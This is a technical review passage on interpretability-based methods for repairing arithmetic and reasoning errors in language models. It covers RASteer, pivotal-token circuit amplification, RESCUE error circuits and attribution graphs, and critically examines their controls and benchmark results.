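But the heads that RASteer scales can also act indirectly. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and the only head that was accurate at three levels is in layer 30, so scaling it changes what all the later layers receive. Part of the repair could come from how those layers respond. An experimenter could test this by adding the extra output after the last layer, so that it affects only the logits.

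### What the gain shows about the cause

Some heads favour the right bracket even in models that get it wrong, so these models don't lack the ability to work out the number. This is more informative than finding that the votes for a wrong token outweigh the votes for the right one, which is true of every wrong answer if the logits are a sum of votes.

RASteer's success supports this finding better than it supports the claim that faulty components cause the errors. Scaling up a correct vote enough will make it win, whether it was outweighed by a few misleading heads or by a slight preference for common tokens spread over thousands of neurons. In the invented tally, switching off C also fixes the three-bracket prompt, with totals of 3 and 4, and leaves the two-bracket prompt right. If particular faulty components cause the real errors, switching them off should fix those errors too, but Rai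 and colleagues don't report trying it.

The work on sign errors has more direct evidence of competition. In Qwen 2.5 72B, the MLP blocks in layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus whichever sign is right, and the MLP block in layer 77 opposes them most strongly when the model writes a plus. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model makes mistakes when nothing opposes its usual push towards minus. Strongly suppressing that push corrected 11 of 39 wrong minus signs in determinant calculations but made 66 of 159 correct ones wrong. Like the boat detector's water component, these layers also help produce right answers.

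The researchers also don't report scaling an equal number of random heads as a matched control for RASteer. The collapse in GPT-2 Medium shows that scaling the wrong heads can do harm. In Pythia, however, scaling either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so the exact choice may matter less in some models. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compared selected heads with random ones, using a different steering method on harder reasoning problems, and found no consistent gain from either. None of the main settings corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the one that corrected 5 also made 4 correct answers wrong.

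The diagnosis also doesn't predict which models RASteer can repair. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate at four brackets, and their 60 top-ranked heads have similar F1 scores. But RASteer fixed only GPT-2 Medium, and Rai and colleagues couldn't find out why.

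## Strengthening the components behind correct mathematical steps

Rai and colleagues knew where to look for the cause of a bracket error because it happens at a known token. A written solution to a maths problem can run to a hundred tokens or more, and a wrong final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) finds the token at which a solution turns from right to wrong, identifies the components that favour the better token at that point, and trains only those components. Like RASteer, the method assumes that sound and faulty mechanisms compete inside the model, but it changes the weights permanently instead of scaling outputs on every run.

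Prakash and colleagues tested it on four open chat models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B and OLMo-2 7B and 13B. The problems came from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a benchmark that turns grade-school word problems into templates and fills in new details to make many variants of each. When they read the models' wrong solutions, they found that most errors were in logic rather than arithmetic.

### The token where a solution goes wrong

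For each problem, the researchers first generate a solution by greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. They then use sampling, which chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, to look for a wrong solution if the greedy answer was right, or a right one if it was wrong. They drop any problem for which sampling doesn't find such a solution.

They then compare the two solutions to find the pivotal token, the one that sends the solution towards a different answer. The simplest method, the prefix rule, picks the first token at which the two solutions differ. In one problem about 67 fourth graders, of whom 38 are girls, Gemma-2 9B's two solutions first differ after the word "girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. But when the researchers gave the model the version with the full stop and let it continue greedily, it still reached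 the right answer, so the punctuation made no difference.

The branching rule tests each token instead. The researchers take the sampled solution, give the model its first k tokens, and let greedy decoding finish the problem. They start with a short opening and add one token at a time. If the greedy solution was right and the sampled one was wrong, token k is pivotal when

answer from the first k − 1 tokens: right

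answer from the first k tokens: wrong

In the fourth-graders problem, this happens after the words "6 girls were absent, but". The model reaches the right answer if the next token is "the" and a wrong one if it is "no", presumably because it then claims that no boys were absent. When the greedy solution was wrong, the rule looks for the first token that changes the answer to the right one.

Each problem then supplies one training example, made up of the text before the pivotal token, the desired token ("the") and the undesired one ("no").

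A token can change the greedy answer only if greedy decoding wouldn't have chosen it anyway, so the effect of training depends on whether the greedy solution was right. If it was right, the model already ranked "the" above "no" and training widens the gap, but if it was wrong, training has to reverse the ranking. Only reversing the ranking corrects a mistake that the model makes under greedy decoding, though widening the gap might help on variants of the problem where the two tokens are closer. Prakash and colleagues don't report how many examples of each kind they had.

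The rule needs only one completion per token, but one completion is an unreliable test. If a model is about equally likely to get a problem right or wrong, a harmless rewording could change whether its greedy answer is correct.

### Other searches for pivotal tokens

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an earlier search for pivotal tokens, which are tokens that change the probability of reaching a right answer by a lot. The search divides a solution into segments and keeps dividing any segment over which that probability changes a lot, until it has isolated single tokens. The results provide pairs of better and worse tokens for training. This method saves computation, but it can miss a pivotal token if the probability falls and then recovers within a segment.

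*Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) avoids testing every position by training one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then comparing the probabilities they give each token. The search in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) is closer to the branching rule but starts only from a correct greedy solution. It replaces each token with the next most likely alternatives and completes the solution greedily each time. A token is critical if all the reasonable alternatives lead to a wrong answer.

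The best evidence that single tokens can derail a solution comes from *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 64 continuations from every position in a solution and recorded how often the model got the right answer. A token counts as a cliff token if this success rate falls by at least 18 percentage points after it. The threshold rises to as much as 24 points where the measurements are noisier.

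To check whether cliff tokens matter, they took incorrect solutions and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff token. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, another set of grade-school problems, a single continuation was right 60% of the time without the cliff token and 23% with it. Because these continuations were new, the gap can't simply come from selecting tokens where the original measurements happened to show a drop.

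However, a solution can still reach the right answer after a cliff token, and the token needn't be the mistake itself. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, but neither token was the miscalculated number. The success rate rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32% still ended with the right answer. A search that assumes a solution goes wrong once and stays wrong will therefore miss some cliff tokens.

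Some of the cliffs are probably measurement noise. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of them occur at tokens the model had a more than 99% chance of writing. Nearly all continuations from just before such a token include it, so writing it can't truly lower the success rate by more than about one point. With 64 samples at each of many positions, some apparent drops of 18 points will occur by chance.

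The measurements also take a lot of computing. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors for only 230 problems and seven models, which makes the branching rule look more attractive because it needs only one completion per token.

### Learning a mask

Once they have the token pairs, Prakash and colleagues use desiderata-based component masking to learn which components to amplify. The "desiderata" are the changes in output the experimenter wants. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), the same method learned which of 1,640 attention heads and MLP blocks to patch in order to change which variable's value a model gave as its answer.

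The search covers individual MLP neurons and three parts of each attention head. The query and key parts determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value part determines what information it takes from them. Each component gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, which changes its output h as follows:

new output = m × 2h + (1 − m) × h = (1 + m) × h

A mask value of 0 leaves the output alone, and a value of 1 doubles it. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts the mask values to minimise

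loss = −(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ × (sum of all m)

The first term rewards a larger logit difference in favour of the desired token. The second applies a small penalty, λ, for each doubled output, so that the mask selects only components that help enough to outweigh it. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.01.

Suppose λ is 0.01, and that doubling head A raises the logit difference by 0.3, doubling neuron B raises it by 0.004, and doubling head C lowers it by 0.2. If the effects are additive, raising A's mask value to 1 reduces the loss by 0.29, so A enters the circuit. B's mask value goes to 0 because the penalty of 0.01 is larger than the gain of 0.004. C's value also goes to 0, although C pushes towards the wrong token. This mask can only amplify, so it leaves harmful components unchanged, whereas *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches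 for components to suppress.

Training adjusts each mask value using a slope equal to the component's activation times its gradient, the same estimate that Khakzar and colleagues used to choose neurons. But training updates this estimate as other components' outputs grow, so the learned mask can partly account for how components work together. The mask also captures effects that pass through later layers, which RASteer's direct votes leave out.

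### Training the selected components

After using the mask to select components, the researchers change those components' weights rather than doubling anything in the repaired model. They take 50 gradient steps, again to increase the logit difference between the desired and undesired tokens, and each step uses all the token pairs. They check accuracy on separate validation problems every two steps up to step 10 and every ten steps after that, and keep the most accurate version.

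This training objective does not penalise changes to the model's other behaviour. A logit difference has no upper limit, so the objective keeps rewarding a wider gap even after "the" is far ahead of "no". The safeguards are training only a small number of components and choosing the training step that performs best on the validation problems.

The training can change the selected components' weights in any way that increases the logit difference, including by changing which tokens a head attends to. It therefore doesn't have to amplify the components, despite the method's name. Prakash and colleagues don't report whether the components' outputs became stronger.

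### Accuracy with and without the mask

To separate the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of choosing components, the researchers also ran the training without a mask, so that it could change every component. They also fine-tuned each model with LoRA for comparison. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test problems, with the new method's results averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Original | Prefix, mask | Prefix, no mask | Branching, mask | Branching, no mask | LoRA |
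|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 41.1% | 44.0% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 84.9% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.9% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 74.2% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

Finding a better token helps. The branching rule beats the prefix rule in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 to 8.5 points, and the two rules produced nearly the same number of training examples for each model.

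Restricting the training to selected components usually makes little difference to accuracy. With the branching rule, the mask raises accuracy by 0.6 points in Gemma-2 9B and 0.2 in OLMo-2 13B, and lowers it by 0.7 in Gemma-2 2B and 1.2 in OLMo-2 7B. These differences are about as large as the variation between random seeds. The only large effect is a drop of 6.2 points in Gemma-2 2B with the prefix rule, possibly because many of the token pairs differ only trivially, such as a comma versus a full stop, so the mask selects components that have little to do with the reasoning.

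The abstract reports gains of up to 11.4 points while changing "as little as 1.59%" of components. Both numbers come from Gemma-2 2B, which gained 12.1 points without the mask. But 1.59% is the largest share in any of the experiments. With the branching rule, the mask selected 0.17% of components in Gemma-2 9B, 0.25% in OLMo-2 7B and 0.44% in OLMo-2 13B.

Even these percentages understate the change, because they count a neuron and a part of an attention head as one component each. In Gemma-2 9B, each part of a head has about 900,000 weights, while a neuron has about 11,000. The mask selected an average of 337 of the model's 672 query parts (16 in each of 42 layers), along with 194 key parts, 135 value parts and 649 neurons. By a rough count, these components contain 6% or 7% of the model's weights.

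That is still a minority of the model, and training it alone works as well as training everything. But Prakash and colleagues don't report a matched control, so another set of components of the same size might have worked too.

### The comparison with LoRA

LoRA did better than branching with the mask on two models and worse on the other two. It gained 16.8 points versus 11.4 on Gemma-2 2B, but only 0.7 versus 5.5 on OLMo-2 7B.

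We can't learn much about localisation from this comparison because the two methods used different training data. LoRA trained on the original training problems (676 to 2,028, depending on the model), while the new method trained on single-token choices in the model's own solutions. Prakash and colleagues chose not to train LoRA on the token pairs because they consider the pairs part of their method, and because the smaller dataset would have left LoRA undertrained.

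The LoRA results were also very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Gemma-2 9B scored 85.0% at one rate and 66.8% at the next higher one. OLMo-2 7B did worse than before training at every rate above its best one, and scored 44.2% at the highest. Learning to imitate solutions written by others may have disrupted how these models normally work through a problem. If so, training on a few choices within their own solutions would disrupt them less, with or without a mask.

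Ko and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison. They trained three models to prefer a better token at the cliff positions, apparently using LoRA, without selecting components. They separated cliffs where the model had written its most likely token despite some uncertainty from those where it had sampled a less likely one. Training on either kind raised all three models' average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

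Training on the cliffs where the model had been nearly certain helped less and barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy. Ko and colleagues think this is because such strong preferences are hard to train away. If many of those cliffs are noise, there may also have been nothing useful to learn from them.

### Effects on other abilities

A narrower update might still be worthwhile if it protected the rest of the model. Prakash and colleagues tested this on MMLU (a large set of multiple-choice exam questions), TriviaQA (factual knowledge), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs). The table shows the changes from the original models, in percentage points, for the versions with and without the mask. Both versions use the branching rule.

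| Model and version | MMLU humanities | MMLU science and maths | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, mask | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, no mask | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, LoRA | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, mask | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, no mask | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, LoRA | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
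| OLMo-2 7B, mask | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2 7B, no mask | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B, LoRA | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2 13B, mask | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| OLMo-2 13B, no mask | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B, LoRA | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.7 | +0.1 |

With the branching rule, the largest loss is 0.6 points with or without the mask, so the mask gives no obvious protection. With the prefix rule, the mask does seem to help. Training Gemma-2 9B without the mask lowered its TriviaQA score by 4.0 points, compared with 0.4 with the mask, and Gemma-2 2B's largest loss was 1.6 points without the mask and 0.7 with it. Perhaps the mask limits the damage when the training examples are poor, but a developer would do better to use the branching rule.

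These benchmarks also aren't very good at detecting damage. At the highest LoRA learning rate, OLMo-2 7B lost almost 30 points on the maths problems, yet its scores on both parts of MMLU rose slightly, its TriviaQA score rose by 1.6 points, and its TruthfulQA score fell by only 2.1. A model can evidently get much worse at writing out a solution without losing its ability to answer short factual questions. Better checks would use tasks that resemble the repaired one, such as planning, writing code or solving other kinds of maths problems.

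### Training and test problems from the same templates

The benchmark has 100 templates with 50 versions of each. Prakash and colleagues split each template's versions into 26 for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing, so a test problem could be the fourth-graders problem again with different details. If "no" tends to be the wrong word after "absent, but" in every version, a model could learn to avoid it there without getting better at finding the relevant facts in a question.

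*GSM-Symbolic* introduced these variants to test whether models can handle such changes, and every model tested did worse on the variants. Learning to handle the changes is a real improvement, but a smaller one than learning to reason better about unfamiliar problems.

Prakash and colleagues trained each model only on templates where its accuracy was below 80% (26 templates for Gemma-2 9B) but tested it on all 100. If the entire 7.4-point gain came from those 26, accuracy on them rose by about 28 points. They report only the overall accuracy. Breaking down the existing results could show whether the improvement extends to the other 74 templates, although the model already did well on those and had less room to improve. A stricter test would be to train on some of the difficult templates and test on the rest.

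Ko and colleagues have evidence that the token-level part of the method transfers more widely. They found their cliff tokens in training problems from GSM8K, the source of the templates, and accuracy also rose on GSM1K and on MATH500, which has harder problems. They didn't restrict the training to selected components, so their results don't show whether a mask would help or hurt transfer.

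## Suppressing and retraining the components behind recurring errors

Prakash and colleagues strengthened components that already favoured the right step and left the harmful ones alone. Liu and colleagues' method, RESCUE, searches for components whose removal turns wrong answers into right ones, then retrains them. They call such a set an error circuit. Switching off an error circuit has to make the error disappear without spoiling answers that were already right, whereas an ordinary circuit has to reproduce a behaviour when everything outside it is off.

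A simpler approach is to look for components that are active when the model is wrong. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for invented facts in *H-Neurons*. In six models, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict whether an answer to a trivia question was false, with 70% to 84% accuracy. But switching off neurons that predict an error doesn't necessarily correct it. When Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) switched off nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons in the same layers. Some of the fall could come from the model admitting ignorance more often, since they counted refusals as wrong.

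### Learning which rows to switch off

Liu and colleagues worked with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, treating each row of the weight matrices in the MLP blocks as a component. Each MLP neuron has a "gate" row and an "up" row of incoming weights, and its activation depends on the product of the two results. Setting either result to zero turns the neuron off. A "down" row combines the activations of all the neurons in a block into one number that the block adds to one coordinate of the residual stream. Setting that number to zero stops the block from changing that coordinate. Each model has about a million of these rows. The search excludes attention heads.

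The researchers first run the model on a collection of questions and put the ones it answers correctly, along with its answers, into a clean set. For each question it gets wrong, another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrects the answer with as few changes as possible, and the result goes into an error set. In one example, Parker buys a $100 string trimmer and a $200 leaf blower, both at 20% off, plus $50 ear muffs. The model took only $20 off the leaf blower and got a total of $310. Gemini changed the discount to $40 and the total to $290, and left the rest unchanged.

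RESCUE then freezes the model's weights and gives every row an adjustable score z, which determines how far the row is closed:

closure = 2 × sigmoid((z₀ − z) / τ) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1

keep = 1 − closure

Here z₀ is the starting score and τ sets how quickly the row closes as z falls. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so every row starts fully open. If z falls by τ, the closure is 0.46 and the keep value is 0.54.

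A half-closed row isn't a removal, so whenever the model runs, the program rounds the keep values to 0 or 1. It closes rows whose values are below a threshold, up to a limit for each weight matrix. Rounding has no useful slope, so the program ignores it when computing gradients, a trick called the straight-through estimator. The search adjusts the scores to minimise

loss = loss on corrected answers + λ₁ × loss on clean answers + λ₂ × average keep value + sensitivity term

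The first two terms are low when the model gives those answers a high probability. The third encourages closing rows, and the last favours closing rows where doing so helps with corrections and keeping open those that the clean answers depend on.

### Why fixed answers can miss a component

When the program scores a corrected answer, the model predicts each token with the correct text before it, but in use it continues from its own text. Suppose the masked model starts Parker's problem by adding the two prices to get $300, and then subtracts $20. The corrected answer never adds the prices first, so the loss gives no direct information about which rows cause that version of the mistake.

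This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that once a model departs from the reference, its later predictions depend on contexts that training may not have covered. Averaging the loss over tokens makes this worse, because in a 100-token solution, the token that determines whether the answer is $20 or $40 may count for only 1% of the loss.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much giving a model correct text during testing can inflate an edit's score. They edited facts in Llama 3 8B and then asked the model about them. When the model received the correct preceding tokens at each step, ROME edits scored 93.0% and WISE edits scored 83.8%. When it had to continue from its own tokens, the scores fell to 85.1% and 59.2%. These answers were only a few words long, and a maths solution gives the model many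 more chances to make a mistake.

RESCUE therefore refines the mask using answers that the masked model writes freely. For each failed question, the program samples four answers. The reward for each combines whether the final answer is right with a score for the reasoning from another language model. The program then compares the four:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

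If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The good answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. This form of reinforcement learning adjusts the mask to make the good answer more likely and the bad ones less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the program relies more on the corrected answer.

Throughout this stage, the program also checks the clean set. If a change would help with the errors but hurt the clean answers, the program removes the conflicting part of the change. It undoes updates that break its accuracy limits on either set.

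### Pruning and retraining

The refined mask may close more rows than necessary, so the pruning step reopens rows in groups, starting with the least firmly closed. A group stays open if accuracy on both sets remains within a small tolerance. The rows still closed at the end form the error circuit.

Liu and colleagues switch the circuit off only to test it. For the final repair, they start from the rows' original weights and fine-tune only those rows on the corrected answers, with extra emphasis on the final answer. This training uses fixed answers again, so the freely written answers influence which rows can change, but not what they learn.

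### Ten recurring mistakes

To study one kind of mistake at a time, the researchers took a maths problem the model got wrong and had Gemini write 100 variants with the same steps but different names, numbers and settings. They did this for five mistakes per model. They also had Gemini reword every problem, and tested the original circuit on the new wording without adjusting it. The table shows accuracy before and after switching off the circuit.

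| Model and type of problem | Original, before | Original, after | Reworded, before | Reworded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: misleading premise | 2% | 93% | 28% | 42% |
| Qwen: tracking changing amounts | 1% | 91% | 17% | 25% |
| Qwen: average without the lowest score | 4% | 94% | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen: total of shrinking groups | 2% | 76% | 1% | 18% |
| Qwen: working back from a multiplied increase | 0% | 91% | 0% | 23% |
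| Llama: gap to a target | 1% | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Llama: scale conversion | 36% | 92% | 35% | 53% |
| Llama: percentage risk | 6% | 95% | 26% | 92% |
| Llama: unit price and total | 31% | 95% | 42% | 94% |
| Llama: fees and change | 24% | 94% | 15% | 75% |

The circuits contain only 0.26% to 0.44% of the rows in Qwen and 0.60% to 0.74% in Llama. The "original" scores include the problems used in the search. Liu and colleagues split each set 4:1 into training and test problems, but they don't report a separate test score in the main text or the appendix.

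We can still work out a minimum. Even if the masked model got all 80 training problems right, a score of 91% means it also got 11 of the 20 test problems right. Nine of the ten repairs scored at least 91%, so each must have solved at least 55% of its test problems. Those circuits do carry over to new numbers, but the repair that scored 76% could have failed every test problem.

Rewording the problems is the stronger test, and all ten circuits passed it to some degree. Llama gained 46.2 points on average, compared with 74.6 on the original wording. Qwen gained only 15.0, compared with 87.2, so it lost about five sixths of its improvement. Some of the mistakes also depended partly on the original wording. On the misleading-premise problems, rewording alone raised Qwen's accuracy from 2% to 28%.

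Even this test is easier than it looks because the reworded problems keep their numbers and answers. Most of them match a problem used in the search, so a mask that had somehow stored the answers could do well. Testing on problems with both new wording and new numbers would rule that out.

The researchers also repeated the whole search on two reworded sets per model. In Qwen, the old circuits had reached 42% and 25% on these sets, while the new ones reached 95% on both and contained about twice as many rows. If the same faulty computation caused the mistake in either wording, the old and new searches should have picked many of the same rows. Liu and colleagues don't report this overlap, which would be worth checking because Cavus and colleagues found that searches for hallucination neurons often picked different neurons when the data was resampled.

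### A mask can learn without finding a fault

The search chooses rows because closing them corrects these errors, so the corrections are weak evidence that those rows caused the errors. With a million switches and 80 problems, the search could also find a combination that produces the right answers by chance.

Researchers have used masks as a substitute for ordinary training. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) adapted models to new tasks by choosing which of their frozen weights to keep. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that further fine-tuning would not improve, then learned which weights to delete. This raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B on an instruction-following test from 59.6% to 65.6%, while deleting random weights lowered it to 58.8%. The method used the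 ordinary training loss and didn't look for faulty weights.

RESCUE's random control doesn't settle whether the method located a fault. For two mistakes per model, Liu and colleagues started from ten random sets with the same number of rows and applied the same two stages of mask training. With these rows switched off, average accuracy was between 0% and 13.5%, and the best single set reached 30%, compared with 90% to 95% for RESCUE. So switching off any few thousand rows isn't enough. But random deletion also failed for Zhang and colleagues, who didn't claim to have found a fault. It's also unclear how far the mask training could move away from the random rows it started with.

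A more informative control would give the search an arbitrary goal, such as making the model answer every problem with the right number plus seven. If the search found an equally small "circuit" for that, its success at correcting errors would be weak evidence that it had found their cause. Cavus and colleagues mention a similar problem with classifiers trained on activations, which can score well even when the labels are random.

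### Repairing a mixture of maths errors

A developer will usually have a mixture of failures rather than 100 versions of the same one, so Liu and colleagues built a mixed repair set for each model from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems. Switching off 1.49% of Qwen's rows raised accuracy on its set from 0% to 50.5%, and switching off 1.40% of Llama's raised accuracy from 6% to 69%. After retraining, accuracy was 53.5% for Qwen and 75.5% for Llama.

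The next table gives public benchmark results after retraining. "Supervised only" uses the rows from the first stage, before reinforcement learning and pruning. MATH-500 has harder problems, and the last column averages eight tests of other abilities.

| Model and version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 80% | 75% | 66.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 88% | – | 66.8% |
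| Qwen, supervised only | 87% | – | 65.0% |
| Qwen, RESCUE | 91% | 78% | 66.6% |
| Llama, original | 73% | 48% | 62.4% |
| Llama, LoRA | 50% | 29% | 56.6% |
| Llama, supervised only | 73% | 42% | 60.0% |
| Llama, RESCUE | 77% | 47% | 61.3% |

RESCUE has the best GSM8K score for both models, and the repair did not use the benchmark questions. Its four-point lead over the supervised-only version is some evidence that freely written answers help, but that version also skips pruning, so either step could explain the lead.

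The 27-point lead over LoRA on Llama isn't very informative, because LoRA left the model 23 points worse than before, and a developer would have discarded that version and tried other settings. Prakash and colleagues had already found that a poor learning rate can ruin a LoRA run. On Qwen, where LoRA worked, the lead is three points. All the GSM8K scores are whole percentages, and the description doesn't give the number of questions. If each test used only 100, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

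The researchers also didn't retrain random rows, so it's unclear whether the gain depends on finding the right ones. Retraining a small percentage of rows still means training many weights, at least 60 million across about 15,000 rows in Qwen's mixed circuit.

### Repairing one mistake after another

In practice, failures turn up over time. Liu and colleagues repaired the five recurring mistakes one after another, starting each search from the model left by the previous repair. After all five repairs, average accuracy on the five sets, measured with ablation, was 90.8% for Qwen and 92.6% for Llama. No earlier repair lost more than eight points.

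Some methods for editing facts do worse. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five batches of 20, accuracy on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. But RESCUE's task was easier, because the problems within each of its batches all follow the same steps.

Llama's MATH-500 score fell from 48% to 42% over the five repairs, and its average on other abilities fell by two points. Qwen lost little, but its score on GSM8K, a general benchmark of grade-school problems, stayed at 80%. This was despite learning to solve five kinds of grade-school problem that it used to get wrong nearly every time. Perhaps those five kinds are rare in the benchmark, or the repairs work only on problems very similar to those in the repair sets.

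### Medical questions

Liu and colleagues also applied RESCUE to MedMCQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions. On the repair set, Llama's accuracy rose from 0% to 81% and Qwen's from 3% to 78.5%. LoRA reached about 65% on both models. But on the full benchmark, Llama stayed at 59% and Qwen went from 59% to 60%.

If a repair corrected the same share of errors on the benchmark as in the repair set and introduced no new errors, the benchmark scores would be as follows.

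| Repair | Before | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Llama, maths | 73% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen, medicine | 59% | 91% | 60% |
| Llama, medicine | 59% | 92% | 59% |

Only Qwen's maths repair carried over fully, and that result is hard to interpret. Retraining Qwen on medical questions raised its GSM8K score from 80% to 86%, more than half the gain from the maths repair, and medical training with LoRA raised it to 85%. Those gains can't come from correcting faulty maths steps, because the medical examples contained none. Both kinds of training may have taught Qwen to reason briefly and end with a clearly marked answer, which makes its answers easier to grade.

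Llama's score on the medical repair set may mostly reflect memorisation, because three quarters of the questions were used for training. A model that had memorised those and guessed among the four options on the rest would score 75% + 25% × 25%, or about 81%, which is what Llama scored. Other explanations also fit, such as somewhat lower accuracy on the training questions and much better accuracy than guessing on the test questions. A separate test score would distinguish between them, and the researchers must have the data to calculate it.

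The flat benchmark score makes a real improvement less likely. Llama originally got 41% of the questions wrong, so correcting even a quarter of those errors would have raised its score by about ten points, unless the repair broke roughly as many answers as it fixed. The repair did lower the model's average score on other abilities, from 62.4% to 59.8%.

Medical errors may not share a single circuit. The discount mistake in Parker's problem can recur in any problem with a percentage, so correcting that step could help with all of them. But a wrong answer about a drug may just mean that the model doesn't know a fact about that drug, and teaching it the fact won't help with other drugs. *Reforming the Mechanism*, which also edits the way models reason, describes a trade-off between generality (an edit carries over to other tasks with the same reasoning pattern) and locality (it leaves other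 reasoning alone). The medical repair of Llama did poorly on generality and not especially well on locality.

Correcting a list of known errors can still be worthwhile if users keep asking those exact questions. But for a fixed list, a developer could store the right answers in a lookup table, which would score 100% without changing the model.

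## Detecting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

RESCUE can select thousands of rows to retrain without anyone knowing what those rows compute. To understand why a model gave a particular answer, however, a developer needs components with recognisable meanings and a record of how they affected one another. An attribution graph is meant to provide both for a single prompt and a single output token. Its nodes are mostly features, and an arrow from one node to another shows how much the first contributed to the second.

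*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the attribution graph method in the form most later work uses. The same team at Anthropic then used it to trace a model's invented answer back to features for familiar names. A Meta-led group trained a classifier to detect wrong reasoning steps from measurements of these graphs.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so the method replaces each MLP block with a more interpretable substitute called a transcoder. A transcoder replaces the block's computation by predicting its output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many features, only a few of which are active on any given token.

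Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. This shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers, which may also happen in the real model.

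The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token. Its average error was 21.7%. The error was 11.5% for an 18-layer research model. When the transcoder replaced every MLP block in that model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out tokens that the model predicted easily, so the match rate would be higher on ordinary text.

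Because a substitute that often gives a different answer can't explain the original model's answer, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors for each prompt, as Marks and colleagues did with their autoencoders. These errors appear in the graph as error nodes. With them included, the substitute matches the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. But an error node has no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one stops there.

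### Tracing one answer

Attention heads cause a different difficulty. Changing a feature can change where a head attends, which makes the feature's effect on later layers hard to calculate. The researchers avoid this by recording the attention weights from the original run and keeping them fixed, along with the model's rescaling factors. A head with fixed weights only multiplies and adds, so the direct effect of one feature on another is

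effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight covers all the routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. The effects on t add up to its total input, and t activates if that total is above its threshold.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.3 from an error node, for a total of 3.5. If the threshold is 2, removing Texas reduces the total to 1.5 and switches the feature off. The arrow from Texas shows an effect of 2.0, so it understates the effect of removing Texas.

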